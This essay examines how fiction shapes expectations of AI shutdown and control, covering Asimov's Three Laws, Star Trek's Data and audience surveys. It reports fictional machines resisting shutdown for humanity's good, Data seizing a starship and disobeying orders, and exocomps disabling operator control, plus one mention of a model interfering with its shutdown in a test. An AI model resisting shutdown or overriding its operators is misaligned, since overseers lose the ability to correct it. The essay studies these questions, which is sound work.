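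Asimov was tired of the plot of *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, in which people create a being that destroys them, and he called the fear behind it the Frankenstein complex. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, the computing consultant Roger Clarke (1993) quotes Asimov's description of his robots as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". Asimov later argued that people expect any tool to be safe, do its job and not fall apart in use, and that the laws only put this into words. A circuit breaker that cuts the power to a faulty drill puts the user's safety ahead of the drill's work, much as the First Law does.

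### How the stories test the rules

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to collect selenium from a pool, which they need to repair the equipment that protects their station from the sun. Speedy's makers had strengthened its Third Law because the robot was expensive, and the engineer gave the order casually. Gas near the pool could damage the robot. *The hermeneutical intractability of Asimov's three laws of robotics* (Coyne, 2015) quotes dialogue explaining that each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, and that the robot follows the stronger one. As Speedy gets closer to the pool, the danger pushes it back harder, until the push balances the weak order. It then circles the pool for hours, babbling Gilbert and Sullivan.

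Calling Speedy back does not work. The engineers use chemicals to increase the danger, but this only moves the balance point. Speedy is harmless and obedient, yet they regain control only when one of them risks his life by walking out into the deadly heat. The First Law then overrides the other two and makes Speedy rescue him.

In "Reason" (1941), a robot running a space station that beams energy to Earth does not believe that Earth exists, and it bars the engineers from the control room. They expect a solar storm to push the beam off course and kill people, but the robot holds the beam steadier than they could have, so they leave it in charge. Clarke attributes the lockout to the First Law, since the robot knows that it can control the beam better than the humans can, and he compares the scene to HAL's struggle with Bowman. Unlike HAL, which kills everyone aboard except Bowman, the robot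 in "Reason" makes people safer by taking control.

"Little Lost Robot" (1947) shows why robots' makers cannot safely relax a law that causes trouble. Staff at a space base work near radiation that is harmless to them for short periods but destroys robots' brains. The robots keep rushing in to rescue them, so the base orders some robots without the part of the First Law that forbids letting humans come to harm through inaction. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin realizes that a robot with the weakened law could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then choose not to. Dropping the weight would not break the law because the robot could still prevent the injury, and letting it fall would only be inaction.

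An irritated engineer tells one of these robots to get lost, and it obeys by hiding among 62 others that look identical. Calvin recommends destroying all 63, but the base refuses because of the cost. She eventually tricks the robot into revealing itself, and it attacks her before the staff destroy it. Clarke concludes from the story that someone has to audit robots, because a partly installed law can be dangerous and cannot be seen from the outside.

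In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four giant computers called the Machines run the world's economy, and small errors start to appear in their results. Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate and remove opponents of the Machines from their positions with as little harm as possible. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity, and they reason that humanity would suffer without them. Protecting themselves therefore becomes part of protecting humanity, which moves self-preservation from the lowest priority to the highest. The Machines, like Colossus, end up ruling people for their own good, but Calvin is pleased with the result.

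Asimov made this extension explicit in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). The Zeroth Law forbids a robot to injure humanity or let it come to harm, and it overrides the other three laws. Two robots work out this law themselves, without an engineer installing it. A human roboticist objects that humanity is an abstraction, so nobody can point to an injury to it as they could to an injured person. One of the robots, Giskard, then lets a villain make the Earth slowly radioactive to push people to settle the galaxy. Its uncertainty about whether it chose correctly destroys its brain.

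### What the laws imply for an off-switch

The Three Laws do not mention an off-switch, but they imply that a robot should obey an order to shut down, because obedience outranks self-preservation. Clarke reads the laws as also requiring a robot to let people dismantle it. In a recording on HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), Asimov explains that a robot protects itself because it is expensive equipment, but must "cheerfully go into self-destruction" when a higher law requires it. This partly answers the worry that machines will resist being stopped, because an Asimov robot ranks its wish to survive last.

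Preventing harm outranks obedience, however, and the robot decides what counts as harm. The following cases apply the laws to an order to stop.

| Order | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An owner tells an idle robot to switch itself off | Obedience outranks self-preservation | It stops |
| A stranger gives the same order | The laws do not rank people | It stops |
| Someone tells a robot to stop while it is pulling a swimmer from the sea | Preventing harm outranks obedience | It refuses |
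| Operators try to stop a machine that believes people will suffer without it | Preventing harm outranks obedience | It refuses |
| Operators try to stop a robot that believes humanity needs it | The Zeroth Law outranks the safety of any one person | It refuses and may injure them |

A robot will refuse an order to stop if obeying would let a person come to harm, because the First Law forbids harm through inaction. Without that clause, a robot could obey almost any order to stop, since stopping seldom injures anyone directly. But the robot in "Little Lost Robot" is dangerous because its First Law lacks the clause. A designer has to choose between a robot that people can always stop and one that will always step in to help them.

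"The Off-Switch Game" by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describes a robot that accepts being stopped because it is unsure what people want and can learn about it from the order. The Three Laws include no such uncertainty. An Asimov robot acts on its own estimate of harm, and if it trusts that estimate more than its operators' judgement, it has a reason to keep running. In some of the later novels, robots on certain planets have a stronger Third Law and question any order to destroy themselves.

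The laws can also make a robot too easy to stop. Clarke notes that they give the owner's orders no priority over anyone else's, and that an attacker could disable a robot guard by telling it to wait. The agent in Perez's study that shut itself down for a stranger had much the same fault. In the recording, Asimov says that a robot obeys "qualified personnel", which would solve this problem, but the written law does not include those words.

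### How engineers and ethicists received the laws

Some engineers drew inspiration from Asimov's stories, though using his laws as a design is much harder. Clarke recounts that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his interest in robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager and later asked Asimov to write the foreword to his robotics manual.

One problem is that nobody has defined "harm". The mind-reading robot in "Liar!" counts hurt feelings as injuries, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* discusses robots that care for elderly people. The laws suit such a robot if its main goal is to keep the person safe, but people also need the freedom to take risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). If the First Law means making harm as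 unlikely as possible, a robot could always do something more to reduce the risk slightly, so it would never get as far as obeying an order. On this reading, the robot would always have a reason to refuse to be switched off.

How well the laws work also depends on what the robot knows. In the novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), a murderer has one robot add poison to a drink and another serve it, and neither knows enough to refuse. Clarke tried to write down the extra rules that Asimov's robots seem to follow, including a ban on acting outside the laws, a duty to do the work they were made for, and a ban on helping to build a robot without the laws. The list kept growing, and each addition brought new problems of interpretation. He concluded that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the idea that a set of rules can reliably control robots.

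Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, and the engineer David Woods objected that Asimov's laws make the robot responsible for safety, when its makers and owners are legally liable. In 2009 they proposed three replacement laws. People may deploy a robot only if the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards. A robot must respond to people according to their roles. It may have enough independence to protect itself, as long as it hands over control smoothly.

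Murphy and Woods's rules deal with stopping a robot more directly than Asimov's do. A robot could ignore a hacker, or ask someone who lacks authority to get a superior to confirm the order. Murphy and Woods accepted that machines must sometimes take control, since aircraft software may have to overrule a pilot when there is no time to react, but they wanted designers to decide in advance when control should pass between person and machine. In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), a post on the website of her research centre, CRASAR, Murphy wrote that people were taking the Three Laws seriously as a framework and that her article with Woods had already brought hate mail.

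British experts had made a similar change by the following year. Two research councils brought them together in September 2010, and Edwards (2010), in *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*, a lawyer's account of the meeting, describes about a dozen and a half people from fields as different as robotics, law and performance. The group's five rules are for people who design, sell and use robots:

- Do not design robots mainly as weapons, except for national security.
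- Make robots comply with existing law, including privacy law, because people are the responsible agents.
- Make them safe and secure, like other products.
- Do not use the illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users.
- Make it possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) explain in *Principles of robotics*, the formal publication of the rules, that Asimov's laws "simply don't work in practice", because no robot can know every way a person might come to harm. Their more important objection is that the laws treat robots as if they were people. The group also removed a phrase that would have let manufacturers build "self-defence" into a robot, which leaves little of the Third Law. They mention off-switches only once, as an example of how a designer might respect rules such as privacy. They suggest a register like the one for cars, so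 that people can find whoever is responsible for a robot that is causing harm. The British standard on robot ethics later incorporated the principles, but in 2023 Bryson added a note to *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) saying that she now preferred the OECD and G20 principles for AI.

Admirers of Asimov reply that these critics are attacking a plot device. Woods partly agreed, saying in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that Asimov never meant engineers to follow the laws to the letter. Asimov himself wrote that the laws had "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts that new stories needed. But when people asked whether anyone would really use them, he answered that they were the only way for rational people to deal with robots. In many of the stories, an expert who understands the laws fixes the problem. The stories are useful for exposing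 gaps in short rules, but they provide little evidence of how often a real robot would fail, because an author chooses how a fictional one does.

### Written principles for AI models

Some older objections to the Three Laws no longer hold. In *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, a University of Memphis page of roboticists' answers to a question about the laws, the computer scientist Doug Blank pointed out that most robots could not recognise a person as a person. Current AI models can identify people in a picture, read the Three Laws and apply them to a situation. The remaining problem is whether they interpret the rules as intended.

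*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares Asimov's laws with Constitutional AI, a training method that uses written principles to critique and revise a model's answers. Both are meant to provide control through rules that anyone can read. The paper warns that even people struggle to interpret such rules consistently, and that AI agents may find it harder. Asimov's robots also physically cannot knowingly break the laws, whereas training on written principles makes a model more likely to follow them but does not guarantee it.

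Researchers have also used the Three Laws themselves in studies of AI models. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reproduces them alongside a test called the ASIMOV Benchmark. In the test, a model judges whether an instruction is desirable in a given situation, with or without a written "constitution" to guide it, and its answer is compared with human judgements. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) includes both the three-law and the four-law versions among its constitutions. In *Emergent Alignment* (2026), a language model is prompted to judge whether an answer complies with the Three Laws and to label it ethical, neutral or non-ethical.

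Copying the laws in full has an odd side effect, because the Third Law requires an AI system to protect its own existence. Asimov included it because robots were expensive. A developer who wanted a model to accept being shut down would have little reason to include it, even as the lowest-priority rule.

### Whether the public knows the laws

Experts often say that Asimov's laws shape what people expect of robots. A roboticist gave the title *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (Robohub, 2023) to a set of guidelines because Asimov's laws are so hard to avoid in public perception. MediaPost's opinion column *I, Consumer* suggests that many people think Asimov's laws are actual laws. *Robots in the Danger Zone* (Robb, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) lists them among the things that shape public knowledge of AI safety, but the study itself asked visitors to a science exhibition about robots in dangerous workplaces,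 not about the laws. These are informed impressions, and none of these sources gives a figure for how many people know the laws or expect a real robot to follow them.

Tellwut's *Asimov's Laws* (2021), an online poll, is weak evidence of how many people know the laws. Of 2,500 votes, 20% were from people who said they were familiar with Asimov's work, 65% from people who said they were not, and 15% from people who were unsure. The voters were volunteers on a site that rewards people for taking surveys, so they do not represent the public. The question was also about Asimov's work in general, and a person can know the laws without having read him. The evidence that lawmakers know the laws is firmer, since the European Parliament cited them in a 2017 resolution on robotics.

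Many people may have learned of the laws through the film *I, Robot* (2004), which opens with them. The trailer also displayed them, followed by the line "Rules were made to be broken". In the film, a central computer decides that protecting humanity means taking away people's freedom, and sends robots to confine them to their homes. The hero has to destroy the computer to stop the robots, so viewers who first learned the laws from this film also saw the laws fail.

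## Data in Star Trek and the right to switch off a person-like machine

In *I, Robot*, the audience wants the hero to destroy the computer. *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994) instead makes a machine, Data, one of its most likeable characters, and then has people try to take him apart. Data is an android who serves as an officer on the starship *Enterprise* and has an off-switch on his back. He is much stronger than his colleagues, has no emotions for most of the series and would like to be human.

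### A switch that Data keeps secret

Viewers first learned of the switch in "Datalore", broadcast on 18 January 1988. The crew finds a disassembled android identical to Data, and the engineers need to look inside Data to put it together. Data shows the ship's doctor, Beverly Crusher, where his switch is and asks her to tell nobody. "If you had an off switch, doctor," he says, "would you not keep it secret?" Unlike people in rebellion stories, who think about the switch as operators who may need it, Data thinks of it as a weak point in his own body and confides in Crusher much as a patient would.

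Data's caution proves justified. The second android, Lore, is malicious and once led a creature that feeds on living things to the colony where he and Data were built. Lore drugs Data and takes his place. According to the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha, he then flicks Data's switch rapidly on and off so that Data shakes, which convinces the first officer, William Riker, that the android on the floor is the dangerous one. Crusher becomes suspicious because Lore, posing as Data, has told her son about switching the other android off, while the real Data wanted the switch kept secret. She finds Data and turns him back on.

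### The hearing in "The Measure of a Man"

A year later, in "The Measure of a Man" (13 February 1989), Data's switch becomes evidence in court. Commander Bruce Maddox, a robotics researcher at the Daystrom Institute (named after M-5's inventor), wants to copy Data's memories into a computer, shut him down and dismantle him to learn how to build more androids. Maddox promises to reassemble him afterwards, but Data concludes that Maddox does not know enough to do it safely. Data also fears that his memories would keep the facts but lose what it was like to live through them. Even Ricochet's *Resolved*, an article arguing that Data is not a person, calls the procedure speculative at best.

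Starfleet, the service that runs the ship, transfers Data to Maddox's command. Captain Jean-Luc Picard at first suggests that the research might be worth the risk. Data points out that the chief engineer, Geordi La Forge, has artificial vision better than human sight, and asks why Starfleet does not make every officer replace their eyes with the same device. Data resigns to avoid the procedure. Maddox replies that Data is Starfleet's property and can no more resign than the ship's computer could refuse a refit.

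The local legal officer, Phillipa Louvois, finds an old law that supports Maddox. Picard challenges her ruling, but her office is new and has no staff, so she appoints him to defend Data and orders Riker to argue for Maddox. If Riker refuses, the ruling against Data will stand. Riker is Data's friend and does not believe the case he has to make. DeCandido (2011) notes in *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch* that Riker smiles when he discovers the off-switch, then frowns as he realizes how much it will help his case.

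At the hearing, Riker has Data bend a metal bar, then removes Data's forearm to show the machinery inside. He describes Data as a collection of neural nets and algorithms that a man built to serve human needs, and says that a man will now shut it off. He presses the switch, and Data slumps forward, no longer able to answer. "Pinocchio is broken," Riker says. "Its strings have been cut." In an essay on the episode, Shapiro argues that removing the arm had already taken away Data's appearance of being a human subject.

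Picard asks for a recess and talks to Guinan, who runs the ship's bar. According to TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*, she tells him that many worlds have had "disposable creatures" who "do the dirty work". Picard realizes she is talking about slavery. Guinan is played by Whoopi Goldberg, a Black American actor, which makes the comparison hard to miss.

When the hearing resumes, Picard accepts everything Riker has demonstrated. He agrees that Data is a machine but says that people are machines too, of a different kind. A human made Data, but parents also make children and do not own them. Riker's evidence could show only that Data is a machine, and Maddox must also show that any such machine is property. The off-switch does little to support that claim, since an anaesthetist can also stop a person's awareness and restore it later without anyone concluding that the patient is an object.

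Picard next asks Data about the belongings he packed when he expected to leave. They include his medals, a book from Picard and a hologram of Tasha Yar, a dead colleague with whom he was once intimate. Data cannot name a practical use for the medals and says only that he wanted them.

Picard then calls Maddox as a witness and asks him to define sentience. Maddox names three criteria, which are intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. He grants that Data is intelligent, since Data can learn, understand and cope with new situations. Picard tests self-awareness by asking Data what he is doing. Data answers that he is taking part in a hearing to decide whether he is a person or property, and that his right to choose, and perhaps his life, is at stake. Maddox admits that this seems to meet his second criterion.

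Before turning to consciousness, Picard asks how many androids Maddox wants to build. Maddox hopes for hundreds or thousands, to replace people in dangerous jobs, and concedes that they would be expendable to some extent. Picard replies that one Data is a curiosity but a thousand would be a race, and that later generations will judge humans by how they treated that race. He asks what Data would be if he were even slightly conscious, and nobody can say how to measure consciousness. He tells Louvois that Starfleet's mission is to seek out new life, and that Data is such life.

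The numbers matter because they make one possible mistake much worse than the other. If Data is not conscious and Louvois lets him refuse, Starfleet loses a research project, but if he is conscious and she rules for Maddox, she may be approving the enslavement of thousands. Picard therefore only has to show that Data's consciousness is a serious possibility. The weakness of his argument is that nobody can rule out consciousness in many other things either, so it depends heavily on the criteria of intelligence and self-awareness to separate Data from the ship's computer. His test of self-awareness is also much easier to pass now than it was in 1989. A current language model could read a description of the hearing and give Data's answer, which alone would not show that it was aware of anything.

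### What the ruling decides

Louvois rules that Data is a machine but not Starfleet's property, and that he has the freedom to choose. She leaves open whether he has a soul, saying, "I don't know that he has. I don't know that I have." Trekkie Feminist's *The Measure of a Man* praises the ruling for its humility on this question. Data formally refuses the procedure, then encourages Maddox to continue his research. Maddox calls Data remarkable, and Louvois notices that Maddox has stopped calling him "it".

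Louvois's decision is narrower than its reputation. She does not find that Data is conscious, or even sentient by Maddox's definition, and she does not address whether switching an android off is wrong. Riker switches Data off in front of her without asking him, and Picard never claims that this injures Data. The dispute is about dismantling Data, who might never come back or might come back changed, whereas switching him off deprives him only of the time he spends off. Afterwards, Data thanks Riker, because the hearing could not have happened if Riker had refused to prosecute.

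The ruling also does not clearly protect any other android. In "The Offspring" (March 1990), Data builds a daughter, Lal, and an admiral orders him to hand her over to Starfleet's researchers. Picard objects that the admiral acknowledges the androids' sentience but ignores their liberties. Lal's brain fails and she dies before anyone can settle the dispute, so the series never establishes how the law would have applied to her.

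Critics with an interest in law have faulted the hearing's procedure. *Disassemble, DEAD! Measure of a Man Revisited* argues that Louvois had no jurisdiction, because a military lawyer handles military offences and nobody accused Data of one. DeCandido, who calls the episode one of *Star Trek*'s finest hours, complains that Riker never cross-examines Maddox or makes a closing argument. A closing argument would have let Riker ask why uncertainty about consciousness should count in Data's favour.

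The hearing reverses the usual plot of machine rebellion. In the films about Skynet and Colossus, people are in danger because they cannot reach the switch, whereas here a man reaches it easily and the danger is what an institution may do to a machine that has hurt nobody. *The Legal Standing of New Life*, an article on the official *Star Trek* website, draws a similar contrast between the familiar fear of robot overlords and a machine whose greatest wish might be to become one of us. HAL was an earlier step in this direction. It begs for its life, but only after killing most of the crew, so the audience can pity it and still want Bowman to finish disconnecting it.

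### Why a crew would still want a switch

In "Brothers", broadcast in October 1990, Data changes the *Enterprise*'s course without warning while the ship is rushing a seriously ill boy to a hospital. He cuts off life support on the bridge, which forces everyone else to leave, but he can stay because he does not need to breathe. He then imitates Picard's voice to give orders to the ship's computer and locks it with a long code. The computer accepts a voice as proof of identity, so it is easily fooled, like the agent in Perez's study that obeyed a stranger. Data's off-switch still works, but nobody can get near enough to press it.

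Data does not know what he is doing and has no grievance. His inventor, Noonien Soong, is dying and wants to see him, so Soong has triggered a homing command that he hid in Data's brain decades earlier. Data regains awareness in Soong's laboratory with no memory of the journey. Soong did not know that a child's life was at stake. The crew could not have foreseen any of this from Data's excellent record, because the command bypassed the character they had come to trust. Data is back at work in the following week's episode.

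In the two-part story "Descent" (1993), Lore switches off Data's ethical program and feeds him anger and other emotions from a stolen chip. Data helps to imprison his friends and begins an experiment on La Forge's brain that will probably kill him. The prisoners restart the ethical program remotely, and Data refuses Lore's order to kill Picard. Unlike the Three Laws in an Asimov robot, Data's conscience is a separate component, so he remains just as intelligent and capable without it.

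Data then shoots Lore and switches him off, and the crew dismantles him. Lore has a brain much like Data's and would easily meet Maddox's criteria of intelligence and self-awareness, but he gets no hearing. The characters evidently believe that a machine can be a person and still be too dangerous to leave running. That position is coherent, since people with full rights can also lose their liberty when they threaten others, but human prisoners get a trial and are not dismantled.

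### The exocomps and the ban on synthetic people

Data has to judge another machine in "The Quality of Life" (November 1992). A scientist called Farallon has invented exocomps, small flying repair robots with no face or voice. One of them refuses to enter a tunnel shortly before an explosion there, and burns out the circuit she uses to give it orders. Farallon thinks the robot is faulty, but Data suspects it was protecting itself and may be alive.

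The crew tests an exocomp with a fake emergency, and it stays when it should have fled. Data repeats the test many times before he and Crusher work out that the exocomp had recognized the danger as false and chosen a tool to turn off the alarm. An exocomp also disables its operator's control to save itself. Writers of rebellion stories use this behaviour to frighten the audience, but Data takes it as evidence that the machine has interests.

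The question becomes urgent when radiation threatens to kill Picard and La Forge on Farallon's space station. Farallon proposes to use the exocomps as bombs and disconnects their command circuits so that they cannot refuse. Data locks the transporter to stop her and disobeys Riker's order to release it. Riker resolves the standoff by having the circuits reconnected and letting the exocomps choose. They reject the plan and devise another, which saves both men but destroys one exocomp. Data later tells Picard that he once had an advocate, but the exocomps had none. The story presents Data's decision as admirable, but from the two men's position, a machine had taken control of the equipment and was letting them die for a principle.

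*Star Trek: Picard* (2020) returns to the workforce that Guinan warned about. Androids doing hard labour at a shipyard on Mars attack it, killing more than 90,000 people and destroying a fleet meant for refugees. The Federation, the government that Starfleet serves, then bans all synthetic people. The ban is a kill switch in the broad sense, since it stops a whole technology by law. Maddox continues his work in secret and builds androids who can pass as human. Years later, Picard learns that saboteurs had taken over the Mars androids to bring about such a ban, and the Federation lifts it. As in "Brothers", someone else had taken control of machines that had shown no wish to rebel.

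Louvois gave Data the freedom to choose so that he could refuse to be shut down, and in the last episode of that season he uses it to ask for a shutdown. He had died saving Picard in the film *Star Trek: Nemesis* (2002), but a copy of his mind survives in a simulation. He asks Picard to end it because he believes that a life has meaning only if it is finite, and Picard does.

### How philosophers and lawyers have used Data

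The best-documented influence is that of law on fiction. Melinda Snodgrass, who wrote "The Measure of a Man", had practised as an attorney, and The Legal Geeks, a podcast on which she discussed the episode, describes her as a graduate of the University of New Mexico's law school. In a 1989 magazine interview quoted in Trekkie Feminist's *How Melinda Snodgrass got her Trek break*, she says the novelist George R. R. Martin encouraged her to try screenwriting. She wrote the script without a commission and delivered it to her agent the day before a writers' strike began. The strike left the producers short of scripts, and they bought hers. Snodgrass has said that most viewers see the episode as Data's story, but she sees it as Picard's, with Data as the catalyst.

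Philosophers have found Data useful because he has some abilities without others that usually accompany them in people. Anand Vaidya, a philosopher at San José State University, opens his 2020 article in The Conversation, *If a robot is conscious, is it OK to turn it off*, with the hearing and asks what gives a being moral standing. He considers Peter Singer's view that it is the capacity to suffer. Data is a difficult case for that view because he meets two of Maddox's criteria but says he has no feelings. In a passage that Mind Matters (2020) quotes, Vaidya reasons that AIs with moral standing might have a right to life, in which case people could not simply dismantle them and perhaps should not interfere with their goals either.

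The second part of that conclusion would be a serious obstacle to any kill switch, because stopping a machine nearly always interferes with its goals. But a right to pursue one's goals has limits even for humans. Few people would say that the crew in "Brothers" had to let Data keep control of the ship while a child was dying.

Ned Block's paper "The Harder Problem of Consciousness" (2002) uses the name Commander Data for an imaginary being that behaves like a person but has a physically different brain. Block argues that we have no rational basis for deciding whether such a being is conscious. *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* (2017), an article in the *Journal of Science Fiction*, connects this problem with the episode and notes that the makers of the series never let viewers find out whether Data is conscious. Vize's philosophy thesis, *Do Androids Dream of Electric Shocks* (2021), opens with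 Data, C-3PO from *Star Wars* and the replicants of *Blade Runner* to ask what people would owe such machines if they existed.

Paul Joseph and Sharon Carton analysed the Federation's legal system in a law journal, and the University of Kentucky used the episode in a course on computer ethics.

A US federal appeals court has also discussed Data. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. Justia's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) records that the Copyright Office refused because the author was not human, and that the appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025. In the opinion, Judge Patricia Millett acknowledged that people might one day build machines that create in response to incentives, as human authors do. Her example was Data, who recites a laboured poem to his cat in the episode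 "Schisms" (1992). She remarked that he might be a worse poet than ChatGPT but that his intelligence is comparable to a human being's. She left it to Congress and the Copyright Office to deal with such machines if they ever arrive.

Millett's *Star Trek* reference is real, but Thaler would have lost without it. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* describes the decision as an easy case that the court resolved with "traditional tools of statutory interpretation". For example, the Copyright Act ties the length of a copyright to the author's lifetime and provides for the author's heirs, which makes little sense for a machine. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case, according to law firm Knobbe Martens' summary, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Because the case concerned copyright, it sets no precedent on whether anyone may switch a machine off.

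All of these writers use Data as an illustration. Their references show that writers can expect educated readers to recognize him, and that he conveniently introduces a hard question. None of them shows that the episode influenced anyone's conclusion, as a judge's reliance on it or a change in viewers' opinions after watching would. Vaidya's argument, for instance, depends on general claims about moral standing and would work equally well with a robot invented for the purpose. The episode could still have influenced which questions people thought worth asking, but a citation cannot establish this either, because a writer may choose a topic first and then look for a familiar example.

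### Whether Data is a fair example

A common objection to using Data in this debate is that the script has already decided the question in his favour. "The Measure of a Man" was the 35th episode of the series, so regular viewers had known him for well over a year. A human actor, Brent Spiner, plays him, and his opponent, Maddox, is so rude that *The Legal Standing of New Life* calls him one of the most unlikable people in *Star Trek*. Women at Warp's *T’Pol’s Book Club #7* says approvingly that Data, like Pinocchio, is a "real boy" from the beginning, and that what matters is that he believes it and the people around him treat him as one. A sceptic would object to exactly this, because real developers can give a machine a pleasant voice and have it talk about its feelings, and neither would reveal whether it has any.

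Lucas Introna objected in a 2009 article in *AI & Society* that the hearing measures Data entirely in human terms, so Data wins by showing how much he resembles the people judging him. His medals and his hologram of Tasha Yar are persuasive because humans keep such things. A machine with real interests but no human habits would do badly in Louvois's court.

Defenders of the episode can reply that the case does not depend on sympathy for Data. Louvois rules without knowing whether he is conscious, and Picard's argument about a thousand androids would apply even to an unpleasant android. Snodgrass also gave Riker a strong demonstration, and the later episodes about Soong's hidden command and Data's missing conscience make him a less comfortable example than his admirers may remember. "The Quality of Life" is also a partial answer to Introna, since the exocomps have no human features to appeal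 to.

The reply is a better defence of the argument than of its effect on an audience. Viewers who have watched Data treasure a picture of a dead friend probably don't share Louvois's uncertainty about his inner life. Even the exocomps turn out to be as clever as Data suspected. None of these episodes shows the mistake that the sceptics worry about, in which people sympathise with a machine that turns out to have no inner life.

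## What surveys and interviews show about fiction and expectations of control

Researchers have to survey or interview people to find out whether fiction has influenced their expectations, because a story can reach millions of people without changing what any of them expects. The answers differ depending on whether researchers ask what people can imagine, what they think will happen, or what they want the government to do.

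### Interviews with Hungarian students

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) give the fullest recent account. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, 30 between October 2021 and April 2022 and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The students were 19 to 23 years old, and none studied a scientific or technical subject or worked in IT. Only 15 said they liked science fiction.

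Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked the students to describe a very bad future and a very good future with AI and robots, without worrying about how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students thought would really happen.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, including at least 35 of the 45 who did not like the genre. Some knew the plots only from friends or internet jokes. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. These plots therefore reach well beyond the people who choose to watch them.

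Only eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had mentioned it unprompted. Those seven may have been right, because a person can use the Terminator as an example without having got any belief from it. The other students' reports of being influenced don't prove that they were, since people often misjudge where their opinions came from. The interviews are better evidence that films give people a shared vocabulary than that films shape their beliefs. About a third of the students used a title in place of a description, including one who answered the question about a bad future with "Like the Matrix!"

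Vicsek and Pinter distinguish imagining a future from expecting it. The students could easily imagine bad futures in detail, including wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing useful left to do. Their good futures were mostly vague or close to the present, such as better healthcare or a robot that washes the dishes, and they named very few hopeful films. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of positive stories rather than a lack of hope, since even students who wanted a good future had trouble describing one.

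Few students expected the bad futures to happen as the films show them. Two considered science fiction highly realistic and six considered it entirely unrealistic. Students typically thought that the films contain some truth but greatly exaggerate it, and that anything so extreme was improbable and 100 to 200 years away. One student said she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection did not expect events to go that way. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more optimistic about AI.

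These answers suggest that films work mainly as narrative templates, and fit less well with a simple version of cultivation theory. The wording of the question may have strengthened the pattern, since asking someone to imagine a terrible future with robots invites a film plot. A question about an AI system failing at a bank might have produced fewer references to the Terminator. Vicsek and Pinter also report nothing about off-switches, so the interviews show how students picture losing control of a machine, but not whether the students think its operators could stop it.

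### Less reliance on films after ChatGPT

ChatGPT appeared between the two rounds of interviews. Many students in the earlier group had no experience of advanced AI, and several had used only assistants such as Siri, which they did not count as real AI. Science fiction was often their main source of ideas about the future. Many in the later group had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they relied less on films. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions.

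Experience with AI did not make everyone less worried about the plots. Some students found the films more plausible because a machine could already hold a fluent conversation, while others felt that using one showed how exaggerated the films were. The two rounds involved different students, and Vicsek and Pinter give no counts for the shift, so its size and how much of it ChatGPT caused are uncertain.

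Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real risk because it resembles a film. Someone who hears that an AI model interfered with its own shutdown in a test might think of HAL and assume that the problem, like a robot war, is a century or two away. Fiction would then make people less prepared for a loss of control, whereas critics usually complain that it makes them too afraid. Vicsek and Pinter infer this possibility from how the students distanced themselves from the films. They did not count students who had rejected a particular warning for this reason.

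American voters also seem able to believe in a catastrophe without treating it as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title somewhat overstates this result, since people can care about an issue without ranking it in their top two. The poll also gives no reason to connect the low ranking with films.

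### Whether viewers of science fiction think differently about AI

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the difference that cultivation theory predicts between frequent and infrequent viewers. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They asked how often people watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, averaging answers to three questions about developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI altogether.

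The study found no overall link between watching science fiction and supporting AI. In the first round, support was 0.04 points higher for each step up the viewing scale, which ran from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. The most frequent viewers would therefore score only about 0.12 points higher than the least frequent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Viewing also did not predict how people's support changed by the second round. Following technology news did, and the change differed by about 0.3 points between people who rarely followed it and people who followed it almost daily.

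Science fiction was linked to support for AI only in combination with people's other habits. The table shows Brewer and colleagues' second-round predictions of support for AI among people at the extremes of each habit.

| Other habit | Rarely watches science fiction | Regularly watches science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Does not follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
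| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Viewers who followed technology news supported AI more, and viewers who often talked about technology supported it less. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable at the time, led viewers to see the menacing machines as exaggerated. Conversations may have had the opposite effect because people find murderous computers more interesting to discuss than helpful ones. These explanations are plausible, but nobody recorded what the respondents read or talked about. Adding the combinations of viewing with news or conversation to the analysis also explained little more of the differences in support, raising the share explained from 48.5% to 49.3%.

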